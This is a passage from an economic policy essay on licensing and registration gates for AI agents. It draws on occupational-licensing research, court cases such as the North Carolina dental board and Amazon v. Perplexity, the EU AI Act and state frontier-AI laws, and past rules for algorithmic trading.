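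To test the competing theories, they looked at what happened after the laws passed. Licensing reduced entry in only four of eleven occupations: architects, dentists, doctors and vets. All but the architects treat people or animals directly, and their mistakes can be disastrous. Doctors' incomes did not rise, and malpractice cases in the state appeal courts increased, probably because the laws made it clearer what a competent doctor should do. A profession that had captured the law for its own benefit would be unlikely to want these results. The requirements that reduced entry most, such as a longer medical degree, were also the most likely to make doctors better.

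The two papers can be reconciled, because risk to consumers explains a good deal about which occupations states regulate, and lobbying helps explain when they do it. Both papers begin or end with a possibly invented story in which a governor asks the representatives of a trade whether they want to protect the public or create a monopoly, and their spokesman replies, "we're interested in a little of each."

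### Dentists and tooth whitening

Sellers can also capture a law after it passes, because American legislatures usually leave the details to a board. In *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth examined 1,790 occupational boards and found that the law required 85% of them to be made up mostly of active members of the profession. The Mackinac Center, a think tank that favours freer markets, treats such control as a sign of capture. Allensworth later attended board meetings in Tennessee for her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025). She describes boards that pursued unlicensed competitors energetically but were lenient with licensed professionals who had harmed people.

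The leading court case concerns North Carolina's dental board, which had eight members: six practising dentists elected by other dentists, a hygienist and one consumer. Around 2003, shops and salons began to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and rarely about injuries. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling the whiteners to stop, some of which warned that they were committing a crime. State law did not mention tooth whitening and no court had ruled on it, but the whiteners stopped offering the service.

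The Federal Trade Commission sued North Carolina's dental board for restraining competition. The board replied that it was part of the state, and states are generally immune from antitrust law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that a board controlled by active members of the profession has immunity only if the state actively supervises it, and that the state's ability to step in isn't enough. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, must have the power to veto or change it, and can't be a competitor in the same market.

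Justice Alito argued in dissent that a board created by a legislature is a state agency regardless of who sits on it, and that the majority had not said how many practitioners it takes to control a board. The ruling makes it riskier for dentists to use a board to keep out competitors, but they can still persuade a legislature to reserve tooth whitening for them by statute.

It soon helped the telemedicine company Teladoc. In 2015 the Texas Medical Board, where doctors held 12 of 19 seats, adopted a rule that would have required an in-person examination before doctors could prescribe by telephone for most new patients. Teladoc sued, and a federal judge blocked the rule. The board claimed immunity, but the judge found too little state supervision to support the claim. Texas changed its law in 2017, and Teladoc dropped the case. A developer whose medical agent ran into a similar rule could make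 the same argument.

### Developers who ask for rules

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He said the rules should not burden smaller companies or open-source developers. Critics suspected that OpenAI, as the leading company, wanted to make it harder for others to catch up. Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous.

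Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies and a government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

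Sacks had made the same charge in October 2025, when Anthropic was supporting California's law on frontier AI. Amodei replied that the law's main duties did not apply to companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had no reason to hurt start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

The first half of that reply is strong, since a rule that exempts small rivals is a poor way to keep them out. The second half is weaker, because Anthropic benefits from start-ups that build products on its models but not from those that build competing models. The November plan could both hurt and help the leading companies. The waiting period would hurt them most, because it would give everyone else time to catch up. The power to block training could help them if officials relied on their judgment of which training was risky.

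People who oppose regulation have interests too. Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A company can profit from a lack of rules as well as from rules that favor it, so either side's motives are a poor guide to whether a rule is good.

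Stigler's evidence also suggests that politics doesn't always favour the largest companies. When the American government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received a quota equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest received 3.8%. Small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators. California's $500 million threshold also favours smaller companies.

None of these proposals would license an AI agent to trade or shop, but licensing such agents could still give large developers a lot of power. A brokerage that needed a licence for its investing agent would depend on the model's developer for test results, and a developer with its own investing agent could be slow to provide them. An authority could prevent this by requiring developers to give the same test results to every deployer at the same time.

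Delaware's bill raises a similar question about who wrote it. Norm Ai, which led the partnership behind the AIC, sells AI agents that check whether companies are complying with regulations. A new kind of company that must log its activities and satisfy a committee would be a natural customer. Norm Ai also knows more than most legislators about supervising agents, which is a good reason to ask for its help. The committee could reduce the conflict of interest by accepting any supervision software that works and by keeping people who sell such software off the committee.

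### Lawyers, therapists and software

Human professions don't need a new law to keep agents out if their existing licence already covers the work.

In the late 1990s, a program called Quicken Family Lawyer used people's answers to questions to fill in more than 100 kinds of legal form, including wills and leases. A Texas committee of six lawyers and three lay members sued its publisher for practising law without a licence. In January 1999 a federal judge agreed and banned the sale of the program in Texas. Within months the legislature changed the law to allow software with a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban.

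DoNotPay is a harder case because its customers could also have been harmed. In January 2023 the company planned to have an AI listen to a traffic court hearing and tell the defendant through an earpiece what to say. Its founder, Joshua Browder, dropped the plan after state bar officials warned that he could be prosecuted and jailed. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it did as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

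Bar officials were therefore right to be suspicious, but the commission could act against the false advertising without a rule that only lawyers may give legal advice. The next company can satisfy the commission by testing its product and telling the truth about the results, but that won't satisfy the bar, however good the product is.

In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, while allowing licensed therapists to use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. The state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers supported the law. Chatbots had given dangerous advice to people in distress, which was a serious reason to act. But the law also protects therapists from a cheap competitor and provides no test that a safe product could pass.

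The immigration findings suggest that more professions will ask for such rules as agents take over more of their work. Their safety concerns will often be fair. A legislature can give these professions part of what they want by setting a standard that an agent could meet, such as an error rate no higher than that of the people who now do the job, instead of reserving the work for humans.

### When a store decides

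A private platform doesn't need legislation to decide which AI agents may use it. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet Assistant shops through the customer's Amazon account, has become the main American test of this power.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken federal and California computer-crime laws by continuing to send agents there after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity said Amazon was trying to suppress a rival that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). An appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

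On August 4 that court, the Ninth Circuit, cancelled the order in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith (*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). The laws apply to whoever "accesses" a computer, and the court thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity did. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent*, explain that the court regarded the assistant as "a tool, not a person". The customer is therefore the one who accesses the store, using the assistant. The court also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

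Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10 the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. By September 21 Amazon was also blocking Meta's Muse from its store (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

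The ruling took away one of Amazon's legal means of keeping agents out, at least for now, but did not require it to let them in. A store that can recognise an agent can still block it with software, and Muse's millions of users did not keep it from being blocked.

Amazon has good reason to be careful, because a fraudster could trick an agent logged in as a customer, and Amazon would probably have to deal with the complaints. But it also earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and an agent that ignores sponsored products threatens that income. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counts, because Amazon doesn't have to justify its decision to anyone.

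Shoppers can get around a platform's ban on their AI agents more easily than a licensing requirement. Walmart agreed in October 2025 to sell through ChatGPT, so a shopper whose agent is blocked by Amazon can send it to another large store. If enough people do, Amazon will lose sales and may lift the block. A licensing board doesn't face this pressure, because an agent that fails a compulsory exam can't trade anywhere in the state. Platforms face less of it where buyers and sellers have few alternatives, so the proposal to stop platforms from refusing certified agents makes most sense there.

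### Which safeguards would help

The dental board had one consumer among its eight members, so the obvious reform is to give people from outside the trade a majority. England has done this for its legal regulators. In 2025 one of them, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The client has to approve each step, the system may not suggest case law, and named solicitors are responsible for its work. This shows that a regulator can set workable conditions for admitting an AI system to a profession, though it is only one case, and English law has long let unlicensed people do more legal work than most American states allow.

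Lay members can't judge a trading agent's safety by themselves. If the developers supply all the tests and experts, a lay board will tend to approve whatever the developers recommend. The board needs money for its own testers, and that money shouldn't depend on how many agents it admits or rejects.

The authority should also publish its standard and say which harm each requirement prevents. A Texas official who had to do this for trucks would have struggled to justify allowing twice the load on roads that passed only one station. The authority would have to keep some test questions secret so that developers couldn't train their agents on them, but it could publish old ones.

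Appeals protect developers whose agents are wrongly rejected, if the people who hear the appeals have no competing product and decide quickly. A two-person start-up might run out of money during a six-month appeal even if it would have won. Buyers need protection too, but a user who would have saved $12 a year with a rejected agent won't hire a lawyer to appeal. A competition authority could appeal on behalf of all these buyers, much as the Federal Trade Commission in effect did for people who wanted cheap tooth whitening.

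Existing agents should have to pass the same test as new ones. Developers who expect an exemption have an incentive to ask for a hard test, and they may ask for a more moderate one if their own agents could fail it.

An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider a licence it would otherwise leave alone. Carollo and colleagues found that states permanently repealed fewer than 5% of the policies in their data. Many of the repeals came after the occupation had almost disappeared, as with watchmakers and people who shoe horses. Others came from courts or expiry dates, and few came from a legislature deciding to end the rule. Delaware's 30-month limit is therefore one of the better features of its bill, although companies that have invested in AICs will lobby to extend it.

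Legislators will also need evidence when the date arrives, but a strict licence tends to prevent anyone from collecting it. Researchers could compare Arkansas teachers who had passed and failed the test only because some who failed were allowed to teach. A regulator could make a similar comparison possible by picking a random sample of the agents that narrowly failed and letting them trade for informed volunteers, with a limit of perhaps $100 each. If those agents did as well as the licensed ones, the pass mark would be too high.

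## What gates cost and whom they keep out

A regulator can find out whether its pass mark is too high by letting a few agents trade even though they failed, but it learns nothing this way about developers who never applied because applying was too expensive. The loss of these sellers is one of the four drawbacks of a gate, along with fees and paperwork, delay, and higher prices.

The four overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. Suppose a developer spends $50,000 on tests and forms for a licence, and its customers then pay $80,000 more in total because it has fewer rivals. Of that $80,000, $50,000 covers the work of testing and filling in forms. The other $30,000 is a transfer from customers to the developer, which hurts customers but uses up no resources.

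### Workers who need a licence

American licences for lower-paid jobs require, on average, nearly a year of education or experience, an exam and more than $260 in fees. These figures, cited in Edwards's *Occupational Licensing*, come from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that fights licensing in court. Applicants usually lose more in earnings than they pay in fees. Someone who could earn $30,000 a year loses $7,500 by spending three months in unpaid training.

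Some U.S. states license occupations that others don't, such as electricians (licensed in Arizona but not New Mexico) and opticians (licensed in Texas but not Louisiana). Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, used differences like these to estimate what happens when a state goes from licensing nobody in an occupation to licensing everybody. They estimated that wages rise by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but the number of workers falls by 29%, so customers get about 27% fewer hours of work.

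Customers who still bought the service lost less than the price increase, because they valued licensed work more. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that the added value offset 80% of the increase. If a $100 job went up to $115, the customer would value it $12 more and be $3 worse off.

Licensing reduced the total value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%, and workers bore about 70% of the loss. Higher wages covered only about 60% of what the required training cost them, and young people delayed entering the occupation by much more than their extra schooling would explain. Where a new law exempts existing workers from the training, they get the higher wages without that cost, and later entrants bear the loss.

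The 12% applies to occupations that only some states license. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers valued licences more in occupations that most states license. Extending that trend to doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses, they estimate that a licence raises what customers will pay by 50%, enough to make it worthwhile. This estimate goes beyond their data, since no state has unlicensed doctors to compare. They also assume that the work harms no third parties and that customers don't underrate training. If either assumption is wrong for investing agents, that could justify licensing them, so the 12% is a poor guide to what such a licence would cost overall.

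States that license an occupation may differ from other states in ways that also affect how many people do the work. Blair and Chung (2018), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, reduced this problem by comparing counties on either side of a state border, which usually share a local economy. They found that licensing cut the supply of workers by 17% to 27%. The border counties come from fewer than half of the states, but the result is close enough to the larger estimate of 29% to make that estimate more believable. Many of the people kept out presumably took other jobs, so the economy didn't lose all their work.

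*Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility* (Jackson, 2023), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, follows about 12,000 workers for 15 months in 54 low- and middle-paid occupations. Licensing reduced the chance that a worker would switch into an occupation by 2.2 percentage points, or 24%. Fees and minimum age and schooling requirements seem to explain most of this. An extra $1,000 in fees, nearly $2,000 in today's money, reduced entry by 1.8 percentage points. Additional exams had no clear effect.

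Jackson's findings suggest that an exam can keep out fewer people than a fee does, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to test AI agents. But Jackson counted exams without measuring how hard they were, and a worker can sit one in an afternoon. For an AI agent, the exam may be the main expense, since somebody has to build the simulations, run them and check the results. Age and schooling requirements have no exact equivalent in software, though requiring developers to have three years of trading records would come close.

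A new licence can also push out people who are already working. Many lactation consultants, who help mothers breastfeed, earn a voluntary certificate. In 2016 Georgia required them to hold a licence, although a state review had advised against it. The law required about two years of college courses and more than 300 hours of supervised clinical work. Edwards reports that it threatened to put 800 consultants out of work, including many with certificates and years of experience. Georgia's supreme court struck the law down in 2023. A government that turned a certificate for AI agents into a licence could do similar damage if it recognised only one of the certificates on sale.

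### Colorado abolishes a licence

Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors in 1983. *Occupational licensing causes a wage premium* (Pizzola and Tabarrok, 2017) compared funeral industry wages in Colorado with those in other states. Wages had moved in parallel until 1983, but Colorado's then grew more slowly for about seven years and ended up about 11% lower. A comparison with a mixture of other states, chosen to resemble Colorado as closely as possible, gave a fall of 8% to 19%.

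Prices fell by nearly 15%, or about $1,200 on an $8,000 funeral, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation. Lower wages can't explain the whole drop, since wages are only part of a funeral home's costs. Cremations also became more common. Pizzola and Tabarrok cite earlier research in which funeral directors who had to qualify as embalmers seemed to steer families towards expensive burials. A licence can therefore raise prices by changing what sellers offer, as well as by reducing their number. If the exam for investing agents tested only complex strategies, developers might stop offering an agent that buys and holds one cheap index fund.

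Colorado is now bringing back the licence for funeral directors after multiple scandals. The operators of the Sunset Mesa Funeral Home promised hundreds of families a cremation between 2010 and 2018 but sold the bodies instead. Prosecutors charged the owners of another funeral home with mishandling nearly 200 bodies, as KUNC's *Colorado to tighten regulations on funeral homes after multiple scandals* (2024) reported. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-173* (2024) requires anyone working as a funeral director in the state to hold a licence from January 1, 2027.

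Tabarrok objects in Marginal Revolution's *Colorado’s Funeral Mistake* (2026) that there is no evidence that abuses were worse in Colorado than in states with licences. That is a fair point about the public debate, but it doesn't show that abuses were equally rare, because nobody seems to have counted them. He is more convincing when he says that hours of training have little to do with crimes like these. The new law requires funeral directors to have a mortuary school diploma, pass a national exam and complete a year of workplace learning, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Regulate Mortuary Science Occupations* (2024). It also requires a criminal record check, which is more relevant to these crimes, though it would not have stopped a first offender. Current practitioners can get a provisional licence if they have worked 4,000 hours, so the burden will again fall mostly on newcomers.

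### The price of getting on a list

In many countries, registration has not cost much less than a licence, though it ought to. *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) recorded what it took to open an ordinary company in 85 countries in 1999. It left out industry-specific requirements, such as environmental permits, so its figures are closer to the cost of registration than of passing a test.

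An entrepreneur in Canada could register a business in two days, with two procedures and $280. In Italy it took 16 procedures, at least 62 business days and $3,946. The average across all countries was about 10 procedures, 47 business days and fees equal to 47% of a year's average income. Counting the wait as lost income raises the total to about two-thirds of a year's income. In the former Soviet republic of Georgia, the official route took 69 business days and $375, but a firm of legal advisers would do it in three days for $610. Such delays mostly affect people who can't pay to avoid them.

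Djankov and colleagues found that countries with more procedures had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, and found no sign that they had better products, less pollution or better health. One explanation is that officials add procedures to collect bribes for waiving them. But countries with weak courts may have more corruption and also rely more on paperwork, so the comparison can't show that the procedures caused the corruption.

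Reforms in Mexico and Portugal give better evidence because both countries introduced them at different times in different areas, so researchers could compare areas that had the new system with areas that didn't have it yet.

Mexico's reform cut the time for municipal registration from about 30 days to at most two for small firms in eligible industries. It also let them postpone health and social security inspections for three months, according to Kaplan, Piedra and Seira (2007). The published version of their study found that the number of new firms each month rose by about 5%, mostly in the first 15 months. Miriam Bruhn's *License to Sell* (2011) found that the same reform raised the total number of registered businesses by 5%, a much larger effect than a 5% rise in new firms. It also found that most of the new owners had worked for wages rather than as unregistered traders, and that existing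 businesses' income fell by 3%.

Portugal's reform went further. Before 2005, opening a company there took 11 procedures, 20 forms, 54 to 78 days and almost €2,000. At the new one-stop offices, it took seven procedures, an hour and €360 (Branstetter, Lima and colleagues, 2014, *Prometheus unbound?*). Start-ups rose by about 17%. If as many would have opened earlier under the easier rules, the old rules had been deterring about one in seven of them. Nationwide, the reform would have added about 4,500 firms and 17,500 jobs in two years, in a country with 400,000 unemployed people.

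The extra firms were mostly small, and many were in farming, construction or retail. They were less likely than earlier start-ups to survive two years. Branstetter, Lima and colleagues also found some evidence in the full study, *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation?*, that these firms were less productive and paid their workers less. The researchers' explanation is that a €2,000 fee won't stop a founder who expects to make €200,000, so it mainly stops people with modest prospects.

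Registering an AI agent should cost far less than Portugal's old system did if the developer can do it online. But at €360 per agent, an owner who used 100 short-lived agents for 100 tasks would pay €36,000, so it would be better to charge once per owner. A register that required a bond or a separate company for each agent would be closer to Portugal's old system.

### Apps that never appeared

The Portuguese result suggests that a moderate entry cost keeps out little of value, but research on phone apps suggests the opposite. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. It doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing an app, but it imposes duties over personal data, with large fines for breaches. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They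 found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave and the number of new apps to fall by half in the following quarters.

When an abandoned app leaves the store, its few users lose little. The new apps that were never released matter more, because nobody knew which of them would have become popular. Janssen and colleagues use a model of the market to estimate that the law reduces consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run. They don't subtract the value of better privacy from this loss, and because the law applied to the whole European market at once, they relied heavily on comparing the market before and after it. The fall in entry is therefore better established than the size of the loss to consumers.

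The disagreement with the Portuguese study is about how much sellers know before they enter. Suppose developers are considering 100 new agents. One will be worth $50 million to its users and the rest will be worth nothing. A developer can keep 30% of the value it creates, and passing the gate costs $200,000 per agent. If developers know which agent is good, its developer expects to earn $15 million and pays the $200,000, and the gate keeps out only failures. If nobody knows, each agent has a 1% chance of earning $15 million, so each developer expects to earn $150,000, which is less than the gate costs, and stays out. Users then lose the $50 million agent, although putting all 100 through the gate would have cost $20 million.

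New kinds of AI agent are probably more like apps than Portuguese shops, because they are cheap to launch and the market is too young for anyone to predict the winners with much confidence. A renamed copy of an existing shopping agent is more like the convenience shop. One way to protect unexpected successes is to let new agents start with a few users under tight limits and pay for the full test only if they grow. Mexico's postponed inspections worked a little like this, though three months of unsupervised trading could be far too long for an agent that moves other people's savings.

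### Being first in the queue

Regulators can take longer to approve a product unlike any they have seen before, and the delay can be expensive. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) studied the approval of high-risk medical devices in the United States. The first device of its kind took about 28 months to approve and later ones about 21, a difference of 7.2 months, or 34%. Stern estimates that the extra wait added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market.

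The technology's novelty explained little of the delay. Approval times fell considerably after the regulator published objective guidelines for that type of device, which suggests that pioneers had spent much of their time working out what the regulator wanted. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that they find it harder to pay for the wait.

A start-up that spends $100,000 a month on salaries would spend $720,000 on them during a 7.2-month wait, more than three times the cost of a $200,000 test. A large company also has to pay its staff while it waits, but it can usually give them other work. The first developer of a new kind of agent would in effect pay to teach the regulator about it, which would benefit the developer's rivals. A regulator could reduce this cost by publishing its tests before accepting applications or by refunding part of that developer's fee.

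### $200,000 for 1,000 users or 10 million

Testing an agent costs about the same however many people use it. If passing a gate costs $200,000, a developer with 1,000 users must recover $200 from each of them, while one with 10 million must recover two cents.

The difference grows when the model changes. If the developer moves to a new model every two months and has to repeat the whole test for each of the six versions in the first year, it would spend $1.2 million. An approved change plan, like those the FDA accepts for medical devices, might reduce the cost of each later version to $10,000.

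| What the developer pays for in the first year | Total cost | Per user, 1,000 users | Per user, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | $200,000 | $200 | $0.02 |
| A full test of all six versions | $1.2 million | $1,200 | $0.12 |
| One full test and five small ones | $250,000 | $250 | $0.025 |
| One test in each of 50 states | $10 million | $10,000 | $1.00 |

A developer with 1,000 users paying $20 a month takes in $240,000 a year. A single test would cost 83% of that, and six full tests would cost five times the developer's revenue. To keep testing within a tenth of its revenue, the developer would need about 8,300 users for one test a year and 50,000 for six.

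The last row of the table is more plausible than it looks. Around 1,100 occupations need a licence, certificate or registration in at least one American state, but fewer than 60 need one in every state, according to the OECD's *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024). Arizona began recognising other states' licences for new residents in 2019, and Edwards counts 17 states that have followed. The case for recognising other states' licences is stronger for software, because an agent runs the same code in every state. Each state would need to test the agent separately only on its own law.

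Many small developers build on the same few models, so they could also share some of the testing. If $150,000 of the $200,000 went on testing the underlying model, and 100 developers could rely on one set of results, each would pay $1,500 for that part and $50,000 for testing its own tools and limits. For a developer with 1,000 users, the cost per user would fall from $200 to about $52.

Even $200 may be worth paying if a bad investing agent would cost its average user $500 a year and the test would prevent half of that loss, saving each user $250. But a household shopping agent is unlikely to waste that much, and its users would be better off with refunds. An agent that buys feed for dairy farmers might never have more than 1,000 users, however good it was. If the gate were costly, those farmers would probably have to use a general agent with less knowledge of dairy cows.

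### What Europe expects its rules to cost

The European Union's AI Act gives some idea of whether $200,000 is realistic. For uses the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. The provider must also confirm that the system complies before putting it on the market, and enter most such systems in an EU database. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses compliance itself, without an outside examiner.

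In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission considered an example of a high-risk system that costs €170,000 to supply. It expected the provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verifying compliance, a total of 5% to 9% of the system's cost. But according to a study the Commission had commissioned, a company without a quality management system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

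The two sets of figures describe different companies. A medical device maker already has a quality management system and could extend it to AI fairly cheaply, while a two-person start-up has no such system to extend. So $200,000 is a reasonable estimate for a newcomer but much too high for an established company in a regulated industry, which makes the advantage of size even larger than the table shows.

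The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, estimated that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels institute that helped write the Commission's study, replied that this estimate counted far too much of Europe's AI spending as high-risk. In their own study, they expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. These figures are forecasts from 2021, before legislators had settled the final text and before AI agents were on sale to households. Nobody has yet measured what companies actually spend.

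The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the dates now planned are December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts. Postponement helps companies that aren't ready more than those that have already paid to comply.

The list of high-risk uses doesn't match the risks of agents in markets very well. It includes hiring, dismissing and supervising workers, so an agent that recruits staff for a café in Stockholm, as Mona did, would probably need to comply. It also includes judging a person's creditworthiness, but not shopping or investing for a customer. A European brokerage could therefore offer an agent like Robinhood's without meeting these rules, although financial law would still apply.

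The Act treats updates much as the change plan does. A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change in the first one. Small companies pay lower fees for outside assessments, and the smallest can use a simpler quality management system. These concessions help more with the paperwork than with the cost of testing.

### Rules that start at $500 million

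Lawmakers can spare small developers by applying a rule only to large ones. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

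A $200,000 compliance bill would be 0.04% of revenue for a company at New York's threshold and 20% for one with revenue of $1 million. The threshold therefore removes most of the unfairness in the fixed-cost example without lowering the standard for the companies whose models are most widely used.

A sharp threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. In France, where many labour rules start to apply at 50 employees, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found an unusually large number of companies just below that size. Few AI companies would turn down growth to avoid one safety report, but an agent start-up might do so to avoid six full tests a year. A duty that increased in steps, such as a short test at 1,000 users and the full one at 50,000, would give companies less reason to stop growing.

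Neither state law is a gate for AI agents, and both leave most of this market uncovered. Robinhood takes in far more than $500 million a year, but it is outside both laws because it deploys other companies' models and doesn't train frontier models. A five-person company that adapts a free model to trade shares is also outside both, as is the owner of a venture with $1,000 and a debit card. The laws focus on catastrophes, which are a good reason to watch the largest developers, but a $20,000 loss caused by a customer's agent is unlikely to count as one.

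Revenue is a poor measure of the harm an agent can do. A start-up with 20 employees might earn $3 million a year from agents that control $1 billion of other people's savings. For investing agents, a threshold based on the money they control would fit the risk better.

Any threshold applied to each company separately can miss the danger of a market panic. Suppose full testing is required at 10,000 accounts, and 200 small brokerages each run 5,000 accounts on the same model. None of them needs a full test, but together they have a million accounts that might all sell on the same morning. To catch this, the authority would have to count accounts by model as well as by company, so even the smallest brokerages would have to report which model they use.

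## Trading algorithms: gates already tried on automated market actors

Exchanges dealt with programs that all sell at once long before brokerages offered AI agents, and several governments have imposed gates on those programs. These gates are the closest precedents for a gate on AI agents, but they are better evidence of how to build one than of whether it improves a market.

A trading algorithm is a program that decides when to send an order to an exchange, for how much and at what price. A pension fund might use one to split a large sale into small pieces so that the sale doesn't push the price down. High-frequency traders use others to buy and sell within thousandths of a second and profit from tiny price differences. Most of these programs can only trade, whereas an AI agent may also do unrelated tasks, such as booking a flight.

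### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, an investment company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. It set the algorithm to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. This usually works, because heavy trading tends to mean there are plenty of buyers. That day, high-frequency traders bought contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth among themselves. If this raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the algorithm would increase its sales from 900 to 2,700, even though no more people wanted to own the contracts.

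The fall spread to shares, and the Dow Jones index lost about 600 points in five minutes. A safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and shares regained most of the loss within about 20 minutes. Before prices recovered, some shares sold for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Rostin Behnam, then a member of the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), dissented from its *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). In his dissent, he recalled the official report's main lesson that an automated sale in a stressed market can cause extreme price movements, especially if the algorithm ignores the price.

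It is hard to see which gate would have prevented this. The seller was an established company, and its algorithm followed its settings exactly. A tester would have noticed the danger only by running the algorithm in a falling market full of other algorithms. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, though how much he contributed to the crash is disputed. Sarao traded from his parents' house in west London, so a gate for large firms would not have covered him.

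Regulators also worried about errors inside a single firm. Knight Capital, a licensed American broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a coding error. It had put new software on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) lists other fears, including overloaded exchange systems and algorithmic traders who can withdraw their offers to buy and sell at any moment.

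### Licensing the firm, the designer or the algorithm

| Rule | What the gate attaches to | What a newcomer must do | If the software changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2013 | The trading firm | Get a financial licence | The licence stays valid |
| EU's MiFID II, 2018 | The firm and its systems | Notify regulators, test, install a kill switch | Test again after a substantial update |
| FINRA, 2017 | The people in charge of an algorithm | Pass an exam | Someone who has passed must be responsible |
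| India, phased in from 2025 | The provider and the algorithm | Get the exchange's approval and tag orders | Register some algorithms again |

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act took effect on May 15, 2013, according to *Frequently asked questions relating to the High-frequency Trading Act* (2013) from BaFin, the country's financial regulator. The act made high-frequency trading on German markets a regulated activity, so a firm that was not already a licensed bank or trading institution generally needed a licence, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Germany Adopts New Prudential Rules for High Frequency Trading* explains. The requirement also covered firms using an exchange member's trading ID. BaFin also notes a ban on access that bypasses the member's own checks on each order.

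Besides licensing firms, the act introduced fees for traders who send too many orders for each completed trade and a duty to flag every order that an algorithm generates, according to FIA's *Regulating automated trading* (2014). Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt exchange, says a trader must explain the strategy and limits behind a flagged algorithm if an authority asks.

MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, has applied since January 2018 and adopted many of the German features. A firm must tell its regulator and the exchange's regulator that it uses algorithms, test them away from the live market, and have a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. High-frequency firms also need authorisation and must keep time-sequenced records of their orders. Exchanges have duties too, such as providing a place to test algorithms and halting trading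 when prices move too sharply. A kill switch would probably have helped Knight more than any examination of the firm, because the fault arose when it installed the software and the losses grew by the minute.

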